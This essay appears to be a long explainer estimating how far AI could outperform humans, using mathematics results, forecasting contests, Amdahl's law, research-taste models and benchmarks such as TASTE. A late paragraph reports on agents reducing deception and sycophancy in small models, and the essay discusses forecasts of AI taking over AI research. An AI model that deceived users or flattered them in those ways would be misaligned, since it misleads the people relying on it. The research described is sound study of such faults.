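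A success rate of 9% shows that the model is far from being able to solve any problem it is given, but it doesn't show that people would do better. All the problems were open, so people had solved none of them, though they may not have tried some of them seriously. Most of the failures also followed a single prompt, and months of guided work on the Riemann hypothesis produced a result that one prompt might never have. The unsolved problems could include some that the same model would solve with more attempts and some that nobody will ever solve.

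A recent race to find unusual elliptic curves shows a different limit. Elliptic curves are given by equations such as *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*, and mathematicians look for points on them whose coordinates are both fractions. A simple geometric rule generates more of these points from a few starting points. A curve's rank is the number of independent starting points needed to generate all the others, leaving aside a few special points. The highest known rank rose from at least 28 in 2006 to at least 29 in 2024. According to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026), searches with AI then raised it to at least 32 between August and November 2026.

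Three steps in three months, after one in 18 years, is a large lead in speed. But the searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, and the main question, whether ranks have an upper limit, is still open. If there is no limit, a finite list of curves cannot prove it.

### Is mathematics mainly proof?

The Navier–Stokes result reminded Tristan Buckmaster, one of the mathematicians involved, of Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask whether mathematics is also about to be "solved", as many people say chess and Go have been. Mathematics cannot be solved the way checkers was, because Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every statement in formal logic, whether it has a proof. However good machines become at proving theorems, there will always be more to prove, so the task itself does not limit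 how far they can surpass people.

Klainerman objects to measuring mathematicians by their theorems. He thinks the creative core of mathematics is finding concepts and that proof mainly confirms discoveries. His best example is the general equation of the fifth degree. Niels Henrik Abel proved in the 1820s that no formula made of ordinary arithmetic and roots can solve it. Évariste Galois then explained which equations have such a formula, by studying the symmetries of their solutions. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof, but Galois's idea changed algebra and spread to the rest of mathematics and to science.

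By that standard, the achievements of 2026 look smaller. Klainerman argues that famous open problems suit AI because people have already stated the problems, developed the relevant concepts and published many of the methods. He thinks OpenAI's result on Navier–Stokes teaches little about real fluids, since the flow it constructs is extremely contrived and probably unstable. He would find it much more important to prove that flows stay smooth from all but rare starting conditions, but he considers such a proof far beyond both people and AI for now.

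In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) describes a similar view among mathematicians, that proofs were always a proxy for human understanding, and suggests giving academic credit for explanations that make a result seem natural. Such explanations are valuable to people whether or not they are useful to machines.

Concepts also help people get around a small working memory. Klainerman himself writes that humans are slow at calculation and compensate by thinking in terms of principles and structures. A machine that can hold a far longer argument in memory may need fewer new concepts to prove the same theorem, so an ugly proof doesn't always indicate weaker reasoning. But Galois's concepts also led to questions that Abel's proof had not raised. A machine that never invented comparable concepts would lack something important, however many problems it solved.

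Little of the evidence so far tests whether machines can propose conjectures and useful definitions, because people have mostly given them ready-made questions. In July 2026, Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal that year, predicted that within a few years AI would surpass people at both tasks as well as at proof. Klainerman calls the prediction irresponsible. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis may provide some evidence once people understand it. If it contains a concept that came from Claude and mathematicians use that concept in other problems, it will be much harder to maintain that machines only answer questions within theories people have built.

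## Are people limited by their brains or by what the world lets anyone know?

People are born with much the same brains as they were 10,000 years ago, yet they can now fly, cure infections and alter the climate. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that biology does not hold people back. They argue roughly as follows:

1. What matters in practice is how much people can change their surroundings. They gained that power by accumulating knowledge and tools, while their biology hardly changed.
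2. Brains are slow, which is why machines are so far ahead at chess. But few real tasks need long chains of fast calculation or very quick reactions. For those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools and stay in charge of the whole system.
3. In many other tasks, some error is unavoidable because the outcome is partly random, and people are already close to that limit.
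4. AI is one more tool, so the right comparison is between AI and people who use AI.

From this they predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams and have simple software. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. Participants in persuasion experiments usually have to give up nothing, or something small such as a £20 bonus, so the results are weak evidence about whether AI could talk someone into doing real harm. The prediction about forecasting is easier to check because forecasting contests publish scores.

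The history in step 1 shows that people can gain a great deal without better brains, but it doesn't show that better brains wouldn't help. The value of a tool depends on the brain that uses it. A chimpanzee, for example, can't use the knowledge in a library.

The comparison in step 4 suits Narayanan and Kapoor's main concern, whether people can stay in control of AI, but it is a poor test of ability because anyone who copies an AI's answers will do exactly as well as the AI. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that when a person and a program play chess as a team, the person can hardly do better than defer to the program. A team that does this plays as well as the program, even though the person would lose almost every game against it alone.

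Step 3 is the most important for headroom, since it would limit machines as well as people.

### How little a perfect forecaster gains

Irreducible error is the error that remains for any predictor, however able, because the outcome is partly random or the information does not exist. A scoring rule that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 makes the idea exact. If someone gives an event a probability *f*, their Brier score is (1 − *f*)² if it happens and *f*² if it doesn't, so lower is better. If the event's true probability is *p*, the expected score is

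*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

On the right, *p*(1 − *p*) is the irreducible error. It depends only on the event. The forecaster can reduce only (*f* − *p*)², the penalty for giving the wrong probability. For an event with a true probability of 0.7, the scores are:

| Forecast | Irreducible error | Penalty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
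| 0.6 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |

A perfect forecaster improves on the person who said 0.6 by only 0.01, or less than 5% of that person's score. The penalty for an error is proportional to its square, so halving the error removes three-quarters of the penalty, and further improvements help less and less. If human forecasts of elections are typically this good, no AI could do much better.

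But the calculation assumes that 0.7 is the best probability anyone could give. Suppose the events that people put at 70% are an equal mixture of two kinds, one with a 95% probability and the other with a 45% probability. Someone who cannot tell them apart says 70% every time, and 70% of the events happen. Their expected score is 0.21, and all of it looks irreducible. Someone who can tell them apart scores 0.15 on average. So more than a quarter of the apparent randomness was ignorance, and nobody could have discovered this just by checking how often the events happened.

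Weather forecasters have found a lot of ignorance of this kind. Peter Bauer, Alan Thorpe and Gilbert Brunet (2015) estimated that forecasts for three to ten days ahead had been improving by about one day per decade, so a five-day forecast was about as good as a four-day forecast ten years earlier. A forecaster in 1975 may have been doing as well as anyone could with the observations and computers of the time, but better observations and computers later removed much of the remaining error. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point that progress comes from tools, and it shows that people can be close to the limit of what today's tools allow while still far from the final limit.

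### What a score of 68.9 means

The best-known forecasters are the superforecasters, people whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues picked for their unusual accuracy. ForecastBench, a test run by Tetlock's Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with AI systems. Someone who always said 50-50 would score 50 on its index, and someone who was always certain and right would score 100. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reports scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems and 62.8 for ordinary people.

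Harford points out that people and machines are both much closer to guesswork than to perfection. But nobody can reach a perfect 100 if the events are partly random, so there may be less room for improvement than this suggests. Harford's examples fit the formula index = 100 × (1 − √*B*), where *B* is the average Brier score. The superforecasters' 68.9 then corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097 and ordinary people's 62.8 to about 0.138. Superforecasters would get 0.097 if every event had a true probability of either 89% or 11% and they always forecast exactly that probability. They would get the same score if the events were much more predictable and their forecasts were well short of the best possible.

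To tell these cases apart, someone would have to run the same events many times, which is possible in a game but not in an election. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, to study forecasts of cause and effect. Researchers can reload a saved game and play on from the same position repeatedly to see the whole range of outcomes. The same method would give the true probabilities, and therefore the irreducible error, so it could show how close people's forecasts come to the limit. The result would apply only to the game, and politics may be more or less predictable than Freeciv.

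Without such a measurement, the best evidence is how forecasters compare with each other. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Harford explains that the main weakness of this comparison is that the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different ones later. The Institute adjusts for difficulty but accepts that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment disputes the finding in *Not So Fast*, saying that language models have not equalled superforecasters in its work for clients. It sells superforecasters' predictions and describes its own sample as small.

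Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's data, found that none of the 527 forecasters tested had reliably beaten the market price they were given. The two that came closest were an AI system and the superforecasters' median. If people and machines with very different strengths all stop at about the same level, that level may be close to the limit of what anyone can predict. But they would also stop there if they mostly copied the price.

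### Have the bots reached a ceiling or just caught up?

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a more direct comparison in which professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same questions. *FutureEval Spring Results* gives as a typical question how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists how a team of the ten best bots has done against the professionals:

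| Season | Bots' average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The scores compare the logarithms of the probabilities each side gave to what happened. On a yes-or-no question, the bots would score about −20 if they said 57%, the professionals said 70%, and the event happened. If the bots had said 69.8% instead, they would have scored about −0.26. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the summer's about 93% of the time, so the result is a statistical tie.

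Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a tie, because they think both teams should end up near the irreducible error and stay there. But bots that were going to become much better than people would also have to match them at some point. The two theories differ about whether the bots will keep improving after that. The bots gained about one point between spring and summer, which is well within the noise, and two seasons are too few to show whether they have levelled off.

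Individual results suggest that the bots, at least, were still making avoidable errors. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, although the two teams tied. The teams probably tied because combining forecasts helped the bots more. It would have cancelled out some of their individual mistakes, which means those mistakes were avoidable.

AI did better in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to anyone. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported in September that an AI had won it for the first time. According to the news agency AFP, AI systems took the top two places.

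Some of that success may be due to stamina. Entrants earn points on each question, so they miss out when they skip one. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that only 51 of the 551 entrants in the summer 2025 Cup forecast more than three-quarters of the questions. A bot can easily answer all of them and update its forecasts every day. De Neufville works with Preseen, which makes AI forecasters, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) still compares results in such contests to exhibition matches and warns against concluding that AI has equalled the best people.

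Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind teams of trained people forecasting geopolitics, whereas the Cup ranks individual entrants on all sorts of questions, so it does not refute their prediction about forecasting. But it does count against their claim that speed rarely matters. De Neufville estimates that a language model can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. For one question in the Cup, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from documents published by Ethiopia's election board, and for another it checked Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. De Neufville thinks people often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take them too long. If so, part of the error in their forecasts comes from not having time to find available information. That part is due to the slowness of brains, even though Narayanan and Kapoor chose forecasting as an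 example of human performance near the limit.

Forecasts about AI also suggest room for improvement. Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Earlier in the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous math problems with a million-dollar prize, by the end of the year. Events with a 5% probability sometimes happen, so one surprise proves little. Repeated errors in the same direction are more likely to come from a mistake in the forecasts, which could be reduced. Some experts Alexander spoke to don't think there is such a pattern.

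Most contests also leave out conditional questions, which matter most for decisions. A government wants to know what will happen to crime if it cuts police funding, not just what the crime rate will be. Alexander says that AI systems did significantly worse on these questions in a test about a year earlier, and that experts think they are still behind the best superforecasters. Parity on ordinary questions may not extend to conditional ones.

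### Nothing in a proof is random

A mathematical statement is either true or false, so *p* is 1 or 0 and *p*(1 − *p*) is zero. A computer scientist who was 90% sure in 2025 that the Exponential Time Hypothesis was true would have a Brier score of 0.81 now that AI has refuted it, and all of that error was reducible. The refutation followed from axioms that everyone in the field already accepted, so it didn't depend on experiments or later events.

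Irreducible error doesn't limit how good a reasoner can be at proof. Some statements can't be proved or disproved from the usual axioms, but that limit applies to every reasoner and doesn't imply that people are close to it. To prove more theorems, people have to find the proofs, and working memory, speed and the choice of which ideas to try all affect how long that takes.

Programming is mostly similar. What a program does with a given input is fixed, unless it depends on chance or on something outside the computer. A perfect reasoner could therefore find every bug before anyone ran the program, while good programmers regularly miss bugs in their own code. But programmers also have to guess what users will want in two years, which the users may not know yet. People could be near the limit on that part of the job because of irreducible error, and still have much room to improve on the rest.

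### Could people explain anything that a machine can?

The physicist David Deutsch denies for a different reason that human brains set a limit. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he describes people as universal explainers, who can come to understand anything that can be understood. A very simple computer can run any program that a more complicated one can, if it has enough time and memory, and Deutsch thinks the ability to create explanations is universal in the same way. People may lack the memory or speed to understand something, but they can use machines to get more of both. On this view, an AI could be another universal explainer, but it could not understand anything that people could never understand.

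The usual reply is that what is possible in principle may take too long in practice. A processor that performs ten billion steps per second completes 36 trillion in an hour, which would take a person working on paper at one step per second more than a million years. Bostrom uses the term "speed superintelligence" for a mind that can do only what a human mind can, but much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it could do four years of doctoral work in about three and a half hours. Even if Deutsch is right about what people can understand, such a mind would make discoveries much faster than human researchers.

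Deutsch's answer about using machines works well for arithmetic, because someone who understands multiplication loses nothing by leaving it to a chip. It works less well when the machine has to find the explanation, because then the ability that matters is the machine's. The person also has to understand the result with their own memory and within their own lifetime. A theory that took 200 years to learn would be within human reach in Deutsch's sense, but no one would live long enough to learn it. Specialists could divide it between them, as they do with very long proofs, but none would understand the whole theory.

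How often this matters depends on whether important ideas have short explanations. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis supports Deutsch's view, since people were explaining simpler versions of the argument within days. The 250,000-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a harder case, but it will also support his view if mathematicians can shorten it to something a person can learn in a year.

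### When only one step gets faster

Even a machine with enormous headroom at one task may add little if other tasks hold up the work. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, pointed this out in 1967 in an argument about computers with many processors. If a share *a* of a job becomes *s* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*)

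The blogger Dubach cites an analysis by the consultancy Bain, which found that writing and testing code makes up about 25% to 35% of software development. If it takes up 30 hours of a 100-hour project and AI does it ten times as fast, the project takes 73 hours, which is 1.37 times as fast. If AI does it instantly, the project still takes 70 hours, which is only 1.43 times as fast. A programmer who wrote and tested code a million times as fast as any person would therefore finish this project only about three hours sooner than one who did so ten times as fast.

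Real data show a similar pattern. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared how much activity changed for developers who adopted AI tools and for similar developers who had not. Autocomplete, which suggests the next few words or lines, raised the number of code changes by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. But MIT Sloan reports that developers started only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software.

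If we treat the 180% increase as coding at 2.8 times the old speed, Amdahl's formula gives a 30% increase in output when coding is about 36% of the work. That share is close to Bain's range, but the match is rough because the number of code changes is an imperfect measure of coding speed: programmers may save their work more often when they use an agent.

Demirer and colleagues describe the effect as a weak link in a chain. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, where zero would mean that the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At 0.25, the standard economic formula with equal weight on each kind of effort implies that unlimited AI effort would raise output by only 26% if human effort stayed the same.

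AI could still raise software output much further. In this study, output is limited by the people who have to decide what to build, review the code and approve its release. If AI took over those steps as well, this limit would disappear. Suppose AI did 95 of the project's 100 hours of work ten times as fast, and the other five hours were spent waiting for users to try the product. The project would then take 14.5 hours, nearly seven times as fast. Under the same law, the gain depends on how much of the work stays slow.

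Some of the limits lie outside the programmers. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces and found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use. Better programmers cannot increase the number of hours people have to spend on apps.

Experiments can limit scientists in the same way. If AI came up with hypotheses ten times as fast but laboratories tested them no faster, most of the hypotheses would go untested.

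Thinking alone cannot remove this limit. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to be strict when experiments involve people, as in drug trials and economic policy, because societies will not let researchers quickly expand such experiments. They contrast self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess in a few hours. The cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because testing on real roads is dangerous.

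Better reasoning can still get more out of each experiment. If one hypothesis in 100 is correct, a laboratory that tests them at random will need about 100 experiments for each discovery. If a machine could pick hypotheses so that one in ten was correct, the laboratory would need only about ten, and would make discoveries ten times as fast with the same equipment. Even perfect choices would yield only one discovery per experiment, or 100 times the original rate, and a five-year drug trial would still take five years. Mathematicians don't have to wait that long, because a proof assistant can check even a very long proof within hours.

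## How much better than the best human could an AI researcher be?

AI companies never have enough computing power to run every experiment their researchers can think of, so a researcher who picks better experiments makes faster progress with the same computers. Forecasters call this skill research taste, which includes choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. *TastyBench*, an attempt to measure taste in language models, treats it as a multiplier on computing power, because a model with good taste can learn more from fewer experiments.

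AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) estimates how far research taste could exceed the human range. The group also published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. In the model, AI first takes over all of a leading company's coding, then matches the taste of its best researcher, and then keeps improving without people. By then the company spends most of its time waiting for experiments, so by Amdahl's law, speeding up coding further hardly helps. Better taste still helps, because research effort in the model is taste multiplied by the rate at which the company completes experiments.

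### Nine standard deviations

The model gives the median researcher at the company a taste of 1. The best researcher, about 3 SD above the median, has a taste of 3.7, which means that the experiments they choose are worth 3.7 times as much. That is close to the factor of four in speed between a typical programmer and one 3 SD above average on Jørgensen's figures. The model's next milestone is a superintelligent AI researcher, whose lead over the best human is twice the gap between the best human and the median:

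1. The best human is 3 SD above the median.
2. Twice that gap is 6 SD, so the AI is 9 SD above the median.
3. Taste grows by the same factor with each SD. If 3 SD multiply it by 3.7, then 9 SD multiply it by 3.7³, or about 50.
4. The AI's taste is therefore about 14 times the best human's (50 divided by 3.7).

The figure of 14 is for a milestone the forecasters set, and their model lets AI improve beyond it. The figure also depends on measuring the gap between the best and median humans in standard deviations. If we measure the gap by the value of an experiment instead, the best human is 2.7 above the median (3.7 minus 1). An AI twice that far above the best human would have a taste of 9.1 (3.7 plus 5.4), only about two and a half times the best human's.

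The result is also sensitive to the first number, because the calculation cubes it. In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project reports that Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, raised the 3.7 to 4, and that another used 4.35. Cubing those gives 64 and 82.

Chess shows how much depends on who counts as the median. Like SDs in the model, equal gaps in rating stand for equal ratios, in this case of the odds of winning. Carlsen's rating is 2804, so a chess player who led him by twice his own lead over the median would need these ratings:

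| Median player | Carlsen's lead | Rating needed |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster (2500) | 304 | 3412 |
| Master (2200) | 604 | 4012 |
| Club player (1600) | 1,204 | 5212 |

The best programs have passed the first of these ratings, if we ignore the differences between human and computer rating lists. The second is roughly Regan and Friedel's estimate for perfect play, so if they are right, no player could ever reach the third. AI companies hire very selectively, so their median researcher is more like a grandmaster than a club player, which makes the milestone easier to reach. For general superintelligence, the model uses a much broader group. Its median professional is the median of everyone who sat the SAT, an American university entrance test, if they had all trained for the job. At some tasks, nothing may be able to beat the best human by twice the gap between the best human and that median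 professional.

### A curve based on twelve answers

Nobody has observed a researcher 9 SD above the median. In a normal distribution, only about one person in nine billion billion is that far out. The AI Futures Project defines such scores by imagining unlimited parallel Earths, each with its own researchers, and ranking the AI among all of them. If the company employed 1,000 researchers on each Earth, it would take about nine million billion Earths to find one at 9 SD. The definition is coherent, but nobody can use it to measure anything. It would also fail if human ability had a genetic maximum that some people come close to, as in one version of Hsu's model. An AI above that maximum would outrank everyone on every Earth and so have no score.

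The evidence that taste grows by a constant factor per SD comes from a survey of 12 people, which the forecasters treat with great caution. They used the answers to estimate how fast taste rises per SD from the 90th percentile to the best researcher, then divided that by the rate from the median to the best. A constant factor would give a ratio of 1. They got 1.01 if the best researcher is the best of 1,000, and 0.95 if the best of 100.

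The model puts a limit on taste, so its curve eventually flattens, though constant growth is a good approximation near the human range. Some limit is plausible. Suppose one in 20 of the median researcher's experiments leads to an improvement, and all improvements are equally valuable. Someone with perfect taste would find an improvement with every experiment, so their taste would be 20 times the median researcher's. The limit would be higher if better researchers also found bigger improvements.

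The table compares constant growth with two S-shaped (logistic) curves that level off at 100 and at 20. These limits are only illustrative. All three curves match at the median and at the best human.

| Limit on taste | 90th percentile | Best human (3 SD) | AI at 9 SD | AI compared with best human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.75 | 3.7 | 51 | 14 times |
| 100 | 1.76 | 3.7 | 36 | 10 times |
| 20 | 1.79 | 3.7 | 16 | 4 times |

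With a limit of 20, the survey's ratio would fall between 0.95 and 1.01, so the survey cannot distinguish that curve from constant growth. Even a perfect survey of human researchers might not, because the curves differ by at most a few per cent within the human range and separate only beyond it.

The true curve could also bend upwards. Good researchers compete with others who are nearly as good, and others have usually found the easiest ideas first. The first AI beyond the human range would have no such competition for ideas that are easy for it but nearly impossible for people. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, finds this argument interesting and suggests looking for the effect at the top of the human range. If the effect is real, the best researcher should be further ahead of the tenth best than the general pattern predicts.

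### The same factor for a different thing

Davidson and Houlden make a similar extrapolation in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* In their illustrative example, making researchers 1 SD more productive has the same effect as tripling their number, which makes progress 1.5 times as fast. Each further SD multiplies the speed by 1.5 again, so 9 SD would make progress about 38 times as fast.

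The AI Futures Project's 3.7 works out to about 1.55 per SD, almost the same as Davidson's 1.5. But Davidson's figure is for the pace of a whole project when its researchers get better at everything they do, while the 1.55 is only for the value of the experiments they choose. Davidson's figure is also an example, not a measurement, so the match doesn't confirm either number.

In Davidson's example, 9 SD would be worth nearly 20,000 times as many researchers. He assumes that enough average people could replace a genius, and that adding so many researchers would keep speeding up progress. He accepts that both assumptions are unrealistic, but hopes they roughly cancel out.

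Davidson's own check shows how uncertain such estimates are. His preferred settings imply that training AI researchers with ten times as much effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) would make them progress four times as fast. When he recalculated this from a survey of researchers and another forecaster's estimate, he got 2.2 times. If effective compute grew 100,000 times, the first figure would give a speed-up of about 1,000 and the second about 50.

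### Will taste improve faster than research gets harder?

An AI with better research taste can help build an AI with better taste still. If this loop is strong enough, progress speeds up even without more computers. But easy improvements run out, so each new one takes more research than the last.

On the December 2025 model's median settings, doubling effective compute improves an AI's taste by about 19%, but the next doubling takes about 24% more research effort. Taste therefore doesn't quite keep up, and each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the one before. The forecasters are very unsure about these settings, and in 38% of their simulations taste improves fast enough that the doublings get faster. The 2026 update makes AI taste improve about a tenth faster and raises the 3.7 to 4. If nothing else had changed, the 19% would become about 22%, still just short of 24%.

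If taste improves by 19% with each doubling of effective compute, going from the best human's level to 14 times that level takes about 15 doublings, or roughly 40,000 times as much effective compute. The AI Futures Project says only some of its model's settings come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

In an earlier forecast by the same group, *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) guessed how long people would take to go from an AI that matches the best human researcher to a superintelligent AI researcher. They assumed that people had to do all the research themselves, with a fixed supply of computers. Their median was 19 years, but the uncertainty was wide, with an 80% chance that the answer was between 2.3 and 380 years.

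They expected AI to do most of this work in practice. They estimated that an AI that matched the best researcher, but ran 30 times as fast and in many copies, would make progress 25 times as fast, and that a superintelligent researcher would make it 250 times as fast. If the speed-up grows steadily from 25 to 250, the 19 years of human work would take three and a half months, and the range of 2.3 to 380 years would become two weeks to six years. They were much less certain about the next step, from a superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence at every cognitive task, which they estimated at 95 years of human work, with a range from 2.4 to a million years.

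### How much better could the software get?

AI can keep improving itself without more computers only while there is better software to find. Davidson and colleagues estimate that software could still become about 13 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more efficient, a factor of ten trillion. They compare the computation that trains an AI model with the computation a brain performs while its owner learns:

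| Step | Estimate | Does it depend on a claim about evolution? |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in a human lifetime of learning | 10²⁴ operations | No |
| Computation to train GPT-6 | 10²⁹ operations | No, it extends a trend in AI |
| Room to match the brain's efficiency | 5 OOMs | No, but it assumes that one operation is equally useful in both |
| Room beyond the brain, from better data | Part of 4 to 12 OOMs | No, it depends on how people learn |
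| Room beyond the brain, from better ways of learning | The rest of the 4 to 12 OOMs | Yes |
| Total | 9 to 17 OOMs, with a midpoint of 13 | In part |

The figure of 10²⁴ is in the middle of Erdil's range for the number of operations a brain performs by age 30. According to the argument about data, the brain gets far too little experience for its size. It has about 100 trillion synapses and lives through a billion seconds in its first 30 years, so it has about 100,000 synapses for each second of experience.

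The evolutionary optimum matters for the last part of the estimate. Davidson and colleagues point to biological constraints, evolution's blind search and how much people vary, but variation among people is little evidence of what lies beyond the best of them. The argument from blind search is also weaker for learning than for proof, because animals have been learning for hundreds of millions of years and those that learned badly left fewer offspring. If selection has perfected any part of reasoning, it is probably learning. The argument from biological constraints still holds, since the best way for cells to learn need not be the best way for a computer.

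### GPT-6 took much less computation than expected

The estimate dates from February 2025, when GPT-6 did not exist. Davidson and colleagues assumed that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as that from GPT-2 to GPT-4. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that OpenAI used just over 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips in its first training run on that scale.

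A chip of this kind can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the run kept 100,000 of them busy 40% of the time, they would perform 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 10²⁷ in three to six months. That is a hundredth of the assumed 10²⁹, which OpenAI would have needed about 32 years to reach at this rate.

The trend broke with GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* explains that GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, probably because OpenAI was under commercial pressure to release GPT-5 quickly.

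With 10²⁷ operations, the room for improvement before matching the brain falls from 5 orders of magnitude to 3, and the total room falls to between 7 and 15, with a midpoint of 11. If GPT-6 is as capable as Davidson and colleagues expected, the other two orders of magnitude are software improvements that have already happened. If it is less capable, comparing it with a human lifetime overrates it, and more room may remain.

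These figures show how much it matters for AI research whether humans are near an evolutionary optimum. If selection had found the best possible way to learn, and no data could be better than what people get, software could still improve by 3 OOMs before it matched the brain. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person, using GPT-6's computers, would then have a thousand human lifetimes of learning. On the AI Futures Project's settings, a thousandfold rise in effective compute multiplies taste by about 5.5, so if such an AI started level with the best human researcher, it would end up with that many times the researcher's taste. With the full 11 OOMs, the same settings give a factor of more than 500, but by then any limit on taste would matter far more than the settings do.

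### Can AI models tell good research from bad?

All of these calculations start from an AI that matches the best human researcher. *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, is the most direct test of whether any model does, at least in judging ideas. Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

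Baig and colleagues built the test from 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale and was strongly confident. A model has to pick the proposal that researcher preferred. Other researchers' scores agreed with that preference 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, got 60%, which is barely above chance with only 92 pairs, and the others did no better than guessing. The models came out between October 2025 and the summer of 2026, when AI made rapid progress in mathematics, but that progress doesn't seem to have carried over to this test.

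Some of the models' errors look easy to fix. Each proposal answers a question about AI safety, and the models focused on how well it did so, even though the instructions told them not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on pairs of proposals that answered the same question, though there were only 18 such pairs.

The human side of the comparison is also uncertain. The researchers agreed with each other about proposals for the same question only 53% of the time before discussion and without the filter for confidence. Their tastes may be unreliable, or the proposals may have been too similar in quality to rank. Either way, if experienced researchers can't agree on which ideas are good, it is hard to identify the person whose taste is 3.7 times the median's.

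A test that relies on human preferences also cannot measure taste far beyond the human level. Suppose two researchers each pick the better proposal with probability *q*, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the probability that they agree is

*q*² + (1 − *q*)²

This is 77% when *q* is about 0.87. A model with perfect taste would then agree with the human choices only 87% of the time, because the other 13% are wrong. That is just ten points above the human score, so the test could not distinguish an AI with five times the best human's taste from one with 50 times.

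### When experiments give the answer

AI does better when someone can check the result of its choices. According to the AI Futures Project's 2026 update, preliminary results from a group called P-Zero Research put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts in research taste on such tasks. The same model did no better than guessing on TASTE. One of TASTE's creators said in an online discussion that they expect this difference, because developers can train models against a clear score. By that reasoning, taste should improve fastest in the parts of research that are most like proof and programming contests.

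In one such case, AI agents at Anthropic worked on ten measurable faults in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, August 2026).

This is better evidence about results than about taste. When every fault has a score, an agent can try many methods and keep whichever scores highest, even if it can't predict which will work. Researchers could isolate taste by giving people and AI the same limited number of experiments and comparing how much each improves the score. This test would still work if the AI were ten times better than any person, unlike a test based on human preferences.

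*Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, a blog post, describes a test in which Anthropic took real research sessions and compared the researcher's next step with one that a model proposed. Claude Opus 4.7's step came out better in 50% of cases and Claude Mythos's in 60%. A chess player who scored 60% against an opponent would be rated only about 70 points higher. Choosing the next step in a project someone else designed may also be much easier than choosing the project.

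### How much of the research does AI lead?

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The share of work an AI leads doesn't show how good its taste is. A company might let an AI that is slightly worse than its staff lead many projects because the AI is cheap and always available. Even if Claude had finished its 26% instantly, research as a whole would have gone only 1.35 times as fast, provided the other 74% took as long as before.

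The 26% also comes from ratings by Anthropic's own models, and estimates from inside AI companies can be too high. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI sped up their coding about four times on average, according to the AI Futures Project. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, measured a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times in its own study. METR thought its result was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

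*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the work of staff at Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.
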